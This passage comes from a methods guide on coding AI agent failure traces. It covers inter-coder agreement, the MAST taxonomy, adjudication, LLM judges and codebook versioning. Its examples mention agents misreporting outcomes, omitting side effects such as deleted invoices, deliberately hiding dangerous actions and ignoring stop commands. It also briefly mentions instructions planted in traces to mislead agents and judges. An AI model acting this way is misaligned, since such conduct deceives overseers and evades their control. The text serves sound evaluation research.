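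The team could instead sharpen the rule that separates the two categories. Perhaps many of the 20 disputed traces contain reports like "I deleted only the cached images", from an agent that had also deleted some invoices. Ana calls this a misreport because the sentence is false, while Ben calls it an omission because the agent left out the invoices. The team could add a line to the codebook saying that a report is a misreport if it denies other actions, with words such as "only" or "nothing else", and an omission if it just doesn't mention them. If this settles half of such cases in a new sample with the same mix, kappa will be 0.85 and the team can keep both categories.

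Merging categories is better when no decision depends on the difference between them, or when the traces don't contain enough evidence to tell them apart. The team should keep the finer labels it already has and publish only the merged count.

Merging also works only on categories that coders confuse with each other. If the team merged "unauthorised access" with "misreports the outcome", all 20 disagreements would remain and kappa would fall to 0.52. Other patterns of disagreement need different repairs.

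| Pattern | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories replace each other in both directions | The boundary is unclear | Add a rule, or merge them if the difference doesn't matter |
| One coder uses a category much more often | The coders require different amounts of evidence | State the minimum evidence and add a borderline example |
| One coder finds a failure where the other finds none | Someone missed it, or they disagree about whether it is a failure | Check the written reasons before changing the definition |
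| A category gets confused with many others | The definition is too broad, or the traces lack information | Rewrite or split the category, or improve the logs |
| Hardly any coder uses the category | The sample has too few examples to test it | Collect more examples |

When a trace can have several labels, the team can't be certain which label one coder used in place of the other's. It can instead list the traces where only one coder chose a given category, along with all the labels the other coder gave those traces.

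### Testing on fresh traces

After Ana and Ben discuss their 20 disputed traces, they will probably agree on all 100. That agreement doesn't show how a third person would label the traces, because Ana and Ben have produced one joint set of labels.

Labelling the same traces again after a revision is only slightly better. The team wrote the new rule to settle those cases, and the coders may remember what they decided. In the example, kappa would be about 1.00 on the old traces and 0.85 on new ones, which include borderline cases that the rule doesn't cover. Only the second figure is a guide to how well coders will agree on the rest of the collection.

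Fresh traces don't help much if the team keeps testing until it gets a score it likes. Suppose a poor codebook has a one-in-five chance of scoring above 0.80 on a small sample. If the team tests it five times and the revisions between rounds don't improve it, it has a 67 per cent chance of scoring above 0.80 at least once. A team should therefore fix the size of its final test in advance and publish the result, whatever it is, along with the scores from the earlier rounds.

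Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, wrote a codebook of ten failures from 720 records of AI agents discussing medical cases. Two clinical experts then independently labelled another 360 records. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.76 across the ten categories, and they found no failure that the codebook lacked. This is stronger evidence than a similar score on the original 720 records would have been, because the codebook was written from those records.

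In a second test from the same study, three medical experts labelled 400 cases. The team had chosen the cases so that a model had found each failure in half of them. Average agreement was lower, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63. Because the sample and the number of coders had both changed, the drop doesn't mean that the codebook had become worse, but other teams using it can't assume they will reproduce the earlier 0.76.

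### How MAST reached 0.88

OPPO's team took one of its seed concepts from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived MAST from about 150 traces of five multi-agent systems, including ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. Six experts coded them to saturation, each spending over 20 hours.

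Three annotators then tested the draft on five traces at a time. Resolving their disagreements took about 10 hours in total, not counting the time spent labelling.

| Test | Traces | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Round 2 | 5 new ones, each from a different system | 0.92 |
| Round 3 | 5 new ones | 0.84 |
| Two systems not used to build MAST | probably 6 | 0.79 |

After Round 1, the annotators rewrote definitions and split, merged, added and removed failure modes until they agreed on all five traces. They drew new traces for Round 2 to avoid testing the taxonomy on the cases they had used to repair it. Round 3 used the same taxonomy. If the team had stopped after Round 2, it would have published an agreement score of 0.92.

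The published figure of 0.88 is the average of Rounds 2 and 3. Leaving out Round 1 is reasonable, because it tested a draft that the team then replaced. But the first version of the paper, from March 2025, says that three annotators labelled 15 traces and reached 0.88, although that score comes from only ten of the traces. The average over all three rounds is 0.67.

Ten traces are very few, although each involves many decisions. The released data set, *MAD*, shows that annotators answer yes or no for each of MAST's 14 failure modes, so five traces require 70 decisions. The percentages in the March version are consistent with 382 "yes" labels across 151 traces, or about 2.5 per trace. If the annotators said yes at that rate and the team pooled their decisions, two annotators would have differed on about 16 of the 70 decisions in Round 1, 2 in Round 2 and 3 in Round 3. The improvement after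 the first round is therefore large, but one or two decisions could account for the later drop from 0.92 to 0.84.

A pooled score is also weak evidence that annotators agree on the rare modes. By the same arithmetic, the rarest of the 14 modes appeared in about 6 of the 151 traces, so ten random traces would contain no example of it about two times in three. The annotators could have understood that mode in completely different ways and still scored 0.88.

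Agreement was also easier to reach because these annotators had just worked out the definitions together, and all 15 traces came from the collection that the team had used to develop the taxonomy. The test on unseen systems is more informative because it used two systems that played no part in building MAST, OpenManus and Magentic-One, and included a new kind of task, general assistant questions. The definitions stayed the same, and kappa was 0.79. The team's human-labelled set contains 21 traces, and the first three rounds used 15, which leaves six for this test. The result is encouraging, but another team should still run its own trial before relying on MAST.

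### The same categories with different shares

MAST has three top-level categories. Their names and shares changed between March and October 2025.

| March 2025 (151 traces) | Share of failures | October 2025 (1,642 traces) | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design failures | 37.2% | System design issues | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 31.4% | Inter-agent misalignment | 32.4% |
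| Task verification and termination | 31.4% | Task verification | 23.5% |

The October figures are the sums of the shares given for the individual failure modes.

The change of names matters little because the descriptions of the three categories are almost word for word the same in both versions, and the 14 failure modes have the same names and numbers. "Premature termination" is still in the third category, although that category's title no longer includes "termination".

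The corpus changed much more, growing from five systems to seven and taking in traces from additional language models. AG2, one of the original systems, supplied about 30 traces in March and 597 in October. A language model assigned most of the labels in both versions. The fall in verification failures from 31 to 24 per cent therefore doesn't show that agents had become better at checking their work. Recalculating the October shares on the original 151 traces would show how much of the change comes from the new material.

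A diagram of the method in the March version of Cemri and colleagues' paper also shows what appears to be an older draft of the list, with 15 failure modes instead of 14. The draft includes "disruptive backtracking", which later disappeared, and lacks "loss of conversation history". It also has "weak verification" and "no or incorrect verification", which became "no or incomplete verification" and "incorrect verification". An agent that skipped a check was therefore grouped first with agents that checked wrongly, and later with agents that checked too little. As a result, counts of mode 3.3 are not comparable between the draft and the final list.

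Old versions of a taxonomy stay in use after a revision. Potato's *Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)*, a guide to an annotation tool, still lists the March category names. This is harmless as long as the failure modes under those names are the same, but a team that uses MAST should say which version its coders used.

### Settling the final label

Agreement scores are calculated from coders' separate labels, but a data set usually needs one final label per trace. Choosing that label is called adjudication. Coders can discuss each dispute until they agree, the team can take a majority vote, or another person can review the evidence and decide.

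Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the last method in *Repair or Resample?*. They wanted to know whether attempts to repair failed agent runs fix the fault or succeed by luck on another try. They collected 536 failed traces from three systems doing web tasks. To identify what had gone wrong in each run, three annotators independently applied four categories adapted from MAST, assigning every category that fit.

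| Category | Fleiss' kappa | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | 0.696 | 91% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.374 | 69% |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 0.718 | 79% |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | 0.688 | 83% |

The weakest category merges two MAST modes, "step repetition" and "unaware of termination conditions". A small sample can't explain its low score, because the 95 per cent interval is narrow, from 0.306 to 0.440. Merging the modes didn't make the category reliable, probably because the main difficulty was deciding when repetition becomes a failure. An agent that tries a broken link twice may be stuck, or it may be sensibly trying again.

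The codebook's rule for this requires that an agent repeat an action, or do something equivalent, after the trace has established that its current plan can't succeed. One justified retry doesn't count, and neither does a retry based on new information. If a problem remains unresolved but the agent doesn't repeat itself, the label is "unresolved runtime condition". Luan and colleagues say that the disagreements motivated this rule, but it is unclear whether the three annotators already had it when they worked. If they did, it didn't prevent the disagreements, and if not, it still needs to be tested on fresh traces.

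A fourth annotator then reviewed every trace along with the first three sets of labels, and could change anything. The final labels differed from the combined initial labels in 113 of the 536 cases. The fourth annotator added 123 labels that none of the others had given and removed 69 that at least one of them had given. In 16 of the removals, all three had agreed that the agent violated a constraint of its task.

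Of the 123 additions, 86 were in the least reliable category, repeated or stalled progress. They make up 30 per cent of that category's 288 cases in the final data, and none of the first three annotators had identified them. The fourth annotator may well have been right, having more evidence and not having to start from scratch. But the final count depends heavily on that one person's judgement, and the kappa of 0.374 measures agreement only among the other three.

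A majority vote among the three annotators would have given quite different results from the fourth annotator's decisions. A full annotation consisted of the categories, a primary category and the step where the failure occurred. In 214 cases, two annotators gave the same full annotation and the third differed. The fourth annotator sided with the majority in 124 of these, with the minority in 48, and with neither in 42. Even when all three agreed, the fourth changed the annotation in 23 of 210 cases.

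To measure the reliability of adjudicated labels, a team needs a second adjudicator to review perhaps 100 of the cases without seeing the first one's decisions. The team should also keep the original labels, since a later user may want to count only the cases that several people recognised. Luan and colleagues released their original labels with the annotators' reasons and evidence.

### Keeping categories that stay unreliable

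Some categories remain difficult after several revisions. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, three experts labelled 50 traces, chosen to represent a larger set of 800, using a list that grew to 45 failure patterns. They took five rounds to reach a kappa of 0.85. The study's description of these rounds mentions only that one sample. If the experts relabelled the same traces each round, some of their agreement reflects memory of earlier discussions.

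The researchers marked one group of patterns, "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability", as lower-confidence. Two of their published examples show why coders might struggle with it. In one run, an agent wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for its next instruction, and stopped without doing any experiments. In another, an agent started a long calculation in the background and asked what the user wanted it to focus on next. Neither run had a user to reply, and both ended without a result. The researchers classified the first as "premature termination", a failure of depth, and the second as "environment interaction failure", a failure of engineering.

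The distinction matters because the first agent hadn't tried to do the work, while the second had misunderstood how its environment operated. But coders who looked mainly at the last message would see the same behaviour in both cases. It might help to have coders check the trace and apply the engineering label if the agent left a job running when it stopped.

Other patterns have hardly any examples to test. "Hallucinated reviewing" is meant for agents that report errors when reviewing correct work. The researchers say their corpus has almost no true cases, and they illustrate the pattern with a borderline one. Experts can all agree that this failure is missing from 50 traces and still have different ideas of what it would look like.

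Keeping these unreliable categories is sensible if the team treats them differently from the others and uses them to flag traces for review. If either coder suspects that an agent has deliberately hidden a dangerous action, a specialist should read the trace, because missing a real case of severe harm may be far worse than reading ten false alarms. The team can then describe the confirmed cases one by one, but it shouldn't publish a rate or a trend for the category.

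### The dispute over agreement scores

Many qualitative researchers don't accept that coders ought to agree. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed an influential form of thematic analysis, regard coding as interpretation. In their view, a researcher's knowledge and experience help create the themes, so two people can read the same interview differently and both produce good work. High agreement may show only that the coders have trained each other to notice the same things. Pressure to agree can also lead them to use shallow codes that are easy to apply.

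Nora McDonald, Sarita Schoenebeck and Andrea Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, examine how researchers who study people's use of computers handle reliability. They argue that agreement scores make sense when the codes are themselves the product, for example when researchers count them or pass labelled data to someone else, but make less sense when codes are a step in developing a theory or when the analysis depends on one researcher's deep knowledge of a setting.

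Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe (2020) defend a wider use of these scores in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*. They argue that a team can measure agreement without believing that each passage has one true meaning. Doing so makes coding more systematic, forces researchers to explain their decisions to one another, and helps outsiders trust that the analysis isn't just one person's impression.

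For an agent taxonomy, whether to set a target for kappa depends on the stage of the work. While coders are still comparing the first traces and forming categories, a target would do harm because it would give them a reason to drop their most interesting disagreements. O'Connor and Joffe's case for discussing differences still applies at this stage, but the discussion is more useful than the score. Once a team publishes counts, the interpretive objection has much less force. If a company says its agents' false reports fell by a fifth, readers can't rely on that claim if another competent coder would have found a rise.

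Braun and Clarke's point about expertise still applies to counts, though. Suppose three coders read a trace in which an agent runs a long query on a shop's live database. Two of them see nothing wrong, since the agent only read data. The third has managed databases for years and notices that the query locked a table, so customers couldn't place orders for ten minutes. This lowers the agreement score like any other disagreement, and a majority vote would delete the only correct label. The team would do better to ask the third coder what she saw and add a locked table to the codebook's examples of harm.

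## Using language models as coders

People may not have time to apply a tested codebook by hand, so the MAST team had a language model assign most of its labels. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It applies an existing codebook, unlike software that derives categories from traces.

### Giving the judge a codebook

The judge's prompt should contain what a human coder would get: instructions, the full codebook entries, a few labelled examples and the trace. A prompt that gives only the name "misreports the outcome" doesn't show that a report that leaves out a deletion belongs in another category. The prompt should ask for a separate answer on every category, with a step number and a short quotation, so a person can check a label without rereading the whole trace. It should also allow "cannot tell" and "none of these" as answers.

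Agent traces can be too long for the judge model to read at once, but a judge given only the last message can't tell whether that message is false. Traces also contain text from web pages and files, and an instruction planted there to mislead the agent may mislead the judge too. The prompt should mark where the trace begins and ends, and tell the judge to treat everything inside as evidence rather than instructions.

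The team then compares the judge's labels with human labels that the judge has not seen. A team with 300 human-labelled traces might put 10 in the prompt as examples, use 90 to find and fix weaknesses in the prompt, and save 200 for a final test. For each category, the team calculates precision, the share of the judge's labels that match the human labels, and recall, the share of the human labels that the judge also assigned.

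Cemri and colleagues' judge for MAST agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.58 without examples and 0.77 with them. With examples, its precision was 0.83 and its recall 0.77. If people had marked 100 failures, such a judge would find 77 of them and add about 16 that nobody had marked. Its total of 93 would be close to 100, even though about one label in six would be wrong, because the missed and added failures nearly cancel. They may not cancel within each of the 14 failure modes.

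Overall scores can also hide complete failure on rare labels. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had a model grade 54 outputs on six kinds of label. Depending on the kind, the model agreed exactly with Reynolds's own provisional labels on 66.7 to 98.1 per cent of outputs. But it missed every output he had marked as risky and all 11 he had marked as partial successes, even though it was given the expected behaviour for each item. Since 36 of the 54 outputs were full successes, a judge that always answered "full success" would have matched 67 per cent of his success labels. Reynolds then tried three judge models with two different amounts of information. No combination found more than 2 of the 11 partial successes, and the combination that was strongest overall never used the "partial success" label.

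### Choosing a fair human baseline

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a search for a model to replace the tracker's current judge. Two experts separately classified 10 incidents under five taxonomies, then agreed on joint labels, and MIT compared eight models' classifications with those labels. On the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the models agreed with the joint labels less than chance would predict. MIT added five clarifications to the prompt, after which Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement with each other on all five taxonomies.

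The final score came from the same 10 incidents that MIT had used to improve the prompt, so it probably overstates how well the judge performs. MIT plans to hold back a separate human-reviewed set.

The comparison also favors the model, because it scores the model against the experts' joint labels but scores the experts against each other. Suppose two experts initially agree on 6 of 10 incidents and settle the other 4 by each conceding two. Each expert's original labels then match 8 of the joint labels. A model that matches 7 beats the human baseline of 6 but does worse than either expert. A fairer test compares the model with one expert at a time, or with joint labels from people whose own scores are not part of the baseline.

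### Agreement among models

If two people who have only the codebook in common choose the same labels, their agreement is evidence that the codebook explains the categories well enough. Two models, however, may agree regardless of the codebook because they learned similar habits from similar training data, so they may also make the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far this reduces the value of a panel. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, or 5.1 per cent of the total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation:

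*n*eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less extreme figure for ten judges, whose votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. In one example, the judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. Treating every vote as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52. Mixing models helps somewhat, since errors had an average correlation of 0.24 across different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

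Disagreement between models is often more useful to a team than agreement. In *MAESTRO* (2026), an agent replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. One judge classified this as an "empty prediction" and another as a wrong fact or entity, though both had the same definitions. A codebook editor can use such a case to write a rule for choosing between the two categories.

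*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) checked models only against models, as Potts and Sudhof did. Agreement among four AI passes over emotional-support conversations, one of them a repeat by the same model, ranged from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.75. These kappas measure how consistent the coding was, not whether it was correct.

If one person writes the prompt and adjusts it until the model's labels match their own, the model is reproducing that person's reading of the codebook. Their agreement doesn't show whether a second person would read it the same way.

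### When the model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies how organisations respond to AI incidents. GPT-5-mini read news articles and listed the actions taken after each incident. It then gave each of 6,893 lists up to five labels from a set of 32. Two annotators labelled 300 of the lists using the same instructions, without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

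| Comparison | Labels in common | Different labels used | Kappa | Identical sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2 | 931 | 1,417 | 0.76 | 81 of 300 |
| Model and annotator 1 | 941 | 1,242 | 0.84 | 145 of 300 |
| Model and annotator 2 | 1,059 | 1,306 | 0.88 | 165 of 300 |

Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that the model differs from the annotators no more than people normally differ from each other, so its labels are good enough for analysing thousands of records together.

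The counts in the table support them more strongly than the kappas do. For each pair, the two counts add up to the number of labels the two coders gave between them, so the model must have given 1,100 labels, annotator 1 gave 1,083 and annotator 2 gave 1,265. On this sample, the model therefore gave at least 900 of the 931 labels that both annotators chose, and at most 31 of its 1,100 labels were ones that neither chose.

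A language model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other without being more accurate than they are. Suppose two annotators share a reading of the codebook, but each slips at random on 10 per cent of yes-or-no decisions. They will agree with each other on 82 per cent of decisions. A model that applies the same reading without slips will agree with each of them on 90 per cent, even if that reading is wrong.

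The study's design also makes some errors hard to detect. Both annotators worked from the model's lists of actions, so they couldn't notice anything it had missed or distorted in the articles. When a different model compared 375 of the listed actions with their sources, it judged 50 unfaithful, mostly because they dropped a hedge or an attribution. The sample was also chosen to include enough records for each label, based on the model's own labels because no others were available yet. Such a sample is better for catching labels the model gave wrongly than for finding rare responses it overlooked, because records containing them had no special chance of selection.

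The overall kappas don't hold for every category. For "conflict of interest protections", kappa was 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and annotator 1. A model judge can't settle what that category means when the annotators checking its labels disagree this much.

### Three models and the OWASP list

In August, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, released its 2026 Top 10 for applications built on language models. The ranking is based mainly on experts' votes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the experts' ranking with 6,639 incidents from public databases. Three language models separately assigned each incident to one of 20 candidate entries or marked it out of scope. Lambros and Wilson then sorted the incidents by whether all three models agreed, two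 agreed, or each chose a different entry.

Much of the confusion was between neighbouring entries. A deepfake video that spreads political lies can count as misinformation, as weaponised abuse of AI, or as an attack that gets past safeguards through images or sound. These entries describe the video's content, purpose and medium respectively, so recording each in a separate field would resolve much of the disagreement, while collecting more votes would not.

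Human checks showed how unevenly the models performed. About 93 per cent of the incidents they filed under prompt injection belonged there, but only 31 per cent of those under "hidden context exposure" and 13 per cent of those under "vector and embedding weaknesses". The simplest correction for such errors is:

estimated true count = judge's count × precision / recall

If a judge files 100 incidents under an entry with a precision of 0.13, about 13 are real. If its recall is 0.5, it found half the real cases, and the estimate is 26. But if the precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, the estimate runs from 10 to 50. Lambros and Wilson used a fuller statistical model that carries this uncertainty into the ranking. (They write that low precision leads to large upward corrections, but low precision lowers an estimate. Only low recall raises it.)

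The table shows the five entries on which the corrected ranking and the experts differed most.

| Entry | Experts' rank | Rank from corrected counts | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Exploitation of tool interfaces | 7 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Weaponised abuse | 17 | 8 | 3 to 15 |

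Most entries' intervals covered ten or more positions. Weighted kappa between the experts' ranking and the incident ranking was 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the incident data neither confirm nor refute the experts' order. Even the narrow interval for misinformation is less reliable than its width suggests, because many of those incidents came from a database of AI harms on which nobody had measured the models' precision.

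The correction also depends on how good the human labels are. One reviewer, who was also the project's author, labelled 1,200 incidents from their text, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. The first labels differed from the models' consensus on roughly 900 incidents (about 75 per cent), and the final labels differed on 553. The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' answer at least about 350 times. Some of those changes probably fixed mistakes, but they mean the final labels are no longer independent of the models they are supposed to test. Lambros and Wilson published both sets of labels, so other researchers can redo the comparison with the first set.

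The paper is inconsistent about incidents that fit no entry. It reports that the models' consensus put 2,394 incidents out of scope, but also that its base classifier never gives that answer. About 38 per cent of the human-checked incidents needed it. Correcting for recall cannot restore a category that a classifier never uses.

The most relevant result for agents comes from a small sample. Lambros and Wilson classified 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and reproduced only 26 per cent of that group's labels.

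### When the model behind the judge changes

Companies update and retire models, and a model's name may come to refer to a newer version without the team changing anything. Suppose a judge finds false reports in 60 of 1,000 traces in March. In April the provider replaces the model, and the new version finds them in 45 of 1,000. The team runs both versions on a fixed set of traces in which people had marked 40 false reports. The old version finds 36 and the new version finds 27, with no false alarms from either. The new version finds a quarter fewer on the same traces, which is enough to explain the whole drop between March and April.

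A judge's classifications can also vary without an update. MIT ran each of its models three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its classification 94 per cent of the time on average, while Haiku 4.5 did so 69 per cent of the time. A team needs to know this background variation before it attributes a small difference to a new version. Changes to the prompt also matter, and Reynolds treats a judge as a new measuring instrument if its prompt has changed beyond variations planned in advance.

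### When the judge ignores a new definition

A team that revises its codebook normally pastes the new definition into the prompt and assumes the judge follows it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 13 judges by asking them to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe. One modified definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, including a question about where to find help.

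On a set of 779 requests in four languages, the judges needed to change more than 15 per cent of their labels to match the new definitions, but they changed only about 5 per cent on average. Even if every change was correct, they missed about two thirds of the changes needed.

The judges had also done just as well on the original task without a definition. Their good scores there came from what they had learned in training, which happened to match the definition. High agreement with human labels therefore doesn't show that a judge used the codebook.

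The judges could follow unusual instructions, since most of them made no mistakes under an absurd definition in which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues kept the modified definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", and removed any mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many labels, though still too few. The most plausible explanation is that safety training gives the judges a firm concept of "unsafe" that a prompt only partly overrides.

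These figures come from single requests, so they may not apply to agent traces. A judge may have weaker prior associations with "omits a side effect" than with "deception". A team can test whether a definition affects its judge's scores by running the judge once with the full codebook entry and once with only the category's name. If the scores are the same, the definition may have no effect on them.

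After a revision, the team should test the judge on traces whose label ought to change. Suppose the team narrows "misreports the outcome" so that the trace must contradict the report, where a lack of evidence used to be enough. The travel agent that treated a pending payment as a confirmed booking should then lose the label. If such traces make up 5 per cent of the check set and the judge keeps applying the old rule, overall agreement drops by only five points, which is easy to miss, while agreement on those traces alone is zero. The team could then try neutral category names, but Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that adapts more readily is also more vulnerable to wrong or irrelevant information.

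### A routine for using a judge

1. Pin the judge. Use a dated model version, and save it with the prompt, settings, codebook version and raw answers. An open-weight model, which the team can store itself, avoids forced retirement.
2. Keep a fixed check set that people labelled independently, without seeing the judge's answers. Include enough examples of each category. A judge that finds all 10 examples of a failure could still be missing 26 per cent of such cases in general. With 30 out of 30, the limit is about 10 per cent.
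3. Rerun the check set whenever the model, prompt or codebook changes, before using the new judge on other traces. Compare precision, recall and the number of labels for each category. If a definition has changed, have people relabel the affected traces first.
4. Send rare, severe and disputed cases to people, along with anything the judge marks "cannot tell".

As with trial rounds for a codebook, the team should set aside some human-labelled traces and test the prompt on them only occasionally, because repeated adjustments may have fitted the prompt to the check set.

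People should also read a random sample of the traces on which several judges agree, since all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were sometimes wrong together. A random sample can still miss many cases of a rare harm. If a judge clears 10,000 traces and people find no harm in a random 300 of them, as many as 100 missed cases could remain. For rare harms, it makes more sense to choose traces by what the agent did, for example by having a person read every run in which the agent deleted live data, whatever the judge concluded.

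## Changing categories through numbered versions

Even if a team keeps its judge, prompt and check set the same, it may still have to change its codebook when agents start to fail in new ways. The earlier data stay usable if the team records the codebook version number with every label and documents what changed in each new version. How much the team can compare across versions depends on the kind of change.

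### Six kinds of change

The examples in this table revise the codebook for the shop's agent and the other four invented traces.

| Change | Example | Old labels | Comparisons that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | "Ignores a stop command" joins the list | They stand, but the new category's earlier count is unknown, not zero | All other categories, if the new one takes no cases from them |
| Split | "Misreports the outcome" becomes "contradicted report" and "unsupported report" | They still fit the old category, but coders must reread each trace to choose between the new ones | The old category with the two new ones combined |
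| Merge | "Misreports the outcome" and "omits a side effect" become "inaccurate report" | They convert automatically | The combined category only |
| Rename | "Unauthorised access" becomes "access without permission" | They convert automatically | All, if the definition stays the same |
| Redefine | "Misreports the outcome" now requires the trace to contradict the report | Some may now be wrong | None for this category until someone recodes the old cases |
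| Retire | The team drops "omits a side effect" | They stand, marked with the last version that had the category | Only periods when the category was in use |

"Combined" means traces with at least one of the labels. If 60 traces contain a contradicted report, 30 contain an unsupported one and 10 of these contain both, the combined count is 80. Adding the two categories would count those 10 traces twice, giving 90, and falsely suggest a rise.

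Widening a category's definition takes far more work than narrowing it. Suppose a team has 1,000 old traces, 60 of them labelled "misreports the outcome". To apply a narrower definition, the team only has to reread those 60, but a wider one means rereading the other 940, since any of them might now qualify. *AgentRx* reports that annotators spent about 22 minutes on each trace. At that rate, rereading would take about 22 hours for the narrower definition and 345 for the wider one.

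### Why a silent redefinition does the most damage

Suppose the team finds 30 misreports a month. In July its coders agree in a meeting that a report also counts as a misreport if the trace merely lacks evidence for it, but nobody changes the codebook or its version number. The July count is 45, and readers of the chart will see a 50 per cent rise in misreports, although the agents' behaviour has not changed since June.

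A new category distorts a chart too, but readers can see that its row is empty for the earlier months and ask why. A redefined category keeps its name and row, so the change is easier to miss. The resulting error is also harder to fix. If the labels carry no version number and the meeting was mid-month, the team can't tell which July labels followed which rule and has to reread them all.

Redefinitions can start with a small difference in wording. *AgentRx* defines "intent–plan misalignment" as an agent misinterpreting the user's goal or constraints and therefore making a wrong plan. A later passage on telling the categories apart describes an agent that understands the intent correctly but still forms the wrong plan. Two coders who relied on different passages would be using different categories under the same name.

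### Freezing a version

The safest time to change a codebook is between campaigns. During a campaign, the team should apply one frozen version to every trace, even if it notices a flaw.

Reynolds found such a flaw in his pilot. In one test item, models received two conflicting instructions about colours and were then told to follow "the previous instruction". The expected answer was to ask which one the user meant. All three models picked a colour, but they didn't all pick the same one. Reynolds had recorded these answers as capability failures, but he now considers that the weakest label in the pilot, because choosing one possible reading isn't an inability. He still kept the expected answer, since changing it after seeing the models' answers would let those answers influence the standard. Reviewers who haven't seen the answers will decide later whether to change it. Until then, he reports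 that the models passed 12 of 24 pairs of items, or 12 of 21 without the disputed pairs.

Freezing the categories also lets researchers test whether they work on new material. In *AgentRx*, annotators reached saturation with nine categories, drawn from three kinds of agent system, which handled retail customers, cloud-service incidents, and general web and file tasks. After the freeze, they recoded their earlier traces and labelled 45 new ones, about a quarter of the benchmark's 170. The new traces came from other published collections, five from each of nine task domains.

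The study uses the 45 traces to check that the categories transfer. They mostly do, but the published shares for this group add up to 97.7 per cent, or 44 of the 45 traces, while those for the other three groups add up to 100 within rounding. The missing trace may be an error in the table, or it may have fitted none of the nine categories. Readers can't tell which, because the taxonomy has no residual category. Up to 6 per cent of further cases like these could still need a new category if all 45 traces fitted, or up to about 10 per cent if one did not.

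Ten of the 45 traces also came from the same data set as the general web and file traces that helped shape the taxonomy, so 35 came from a new source.

One result is a reason not to remove empty categories before a freeze. "Invalid invocation", for a malformed call to a tool, was never the decisive failure in the 125 traces from the original three groups, but it was in one of the 45 new traces. A team that had removed its empty categories would have had to force that trace into a category that didn't fit.

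Agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.89 across three pairs of annotators, but the team measured it on 30 traces from the original groups. They then reviewed the disagreements to refine the definitions. It is unclear whether they did this before or after the freeze, so the 0.89 may apply to a slightly earlier version of the definitions than the one used for the final labels.

### From unmatched cases to a new version

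1. Freeze a version before the campaign starts and write its number on every label.
2. Put cases that fit no category under "other", with a note on what happened, which category came closest and why it didn't fit. Keep "other" separate from "cannot tell", which is for traces that lack evidence.
3. Review these notes on set dates, and sooner if "other" passes a share of cases that the team chose in advance.
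4. Write the proposed change and have coders test it on traces that nobody used to write it. They should also label a set of old traces under both versions, known as a bridge sample.
5. Publish the new version with a change log, and start using it in the next campaign.
6. Recode the old cases that the change affects, or mark them as belonging to the old version.

The trigger in step 3 needs enough cases to be reliable. Suppose the team reviews its categories when "other" exceeds 5 per cent of cases, and the true share is 3 per cent. A campaign with 40 cases would have about a 12 per cent chance of triggering a review by luck, compared with about 1 per cent for a campaign with 400 cases. One severe case that fits no category should prompt a review whatever the share.

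Coders tend to put odd cases under the nearest label, so it helps to let them mark any label they give as a "poor fit". The reviewer then reads those cases along with the ones under "other".

The change log should let someone who wasn't there work out which numbers they can compare. An entry for the split in the first table might read:

> In version 2.0 (1 October), we split "misreports the outcome" into "contradicted report" and "unsupported report" because engineers fix them differently (see traces 118, 204 and 377). Two coders new to the codebook tested the split on 150 fresh traces, with an alpha of 0.81 for the first category and 0.74 for the second. We recoded the 60 cases from July to September, and older cases keep their 1.0 label. You can compare the total for the two new categories with the old category's count for any period, but the new categories have no separate counts before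 July.

The team in this example recoded only three months of data, which is often the sensible compromise. The team should store the new labels beside the old ones, because someone may later need to reproduce a figure published under version 1.0.

A change that could move even one case to another category should get a new main version number, while corrections of typing errors can go into a minor version such as 2.1. Adding an example to an entry often calls for a new main number too, because coders rely heavily on examples when a case is borderline.

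### How MITRE numbers its catalogues

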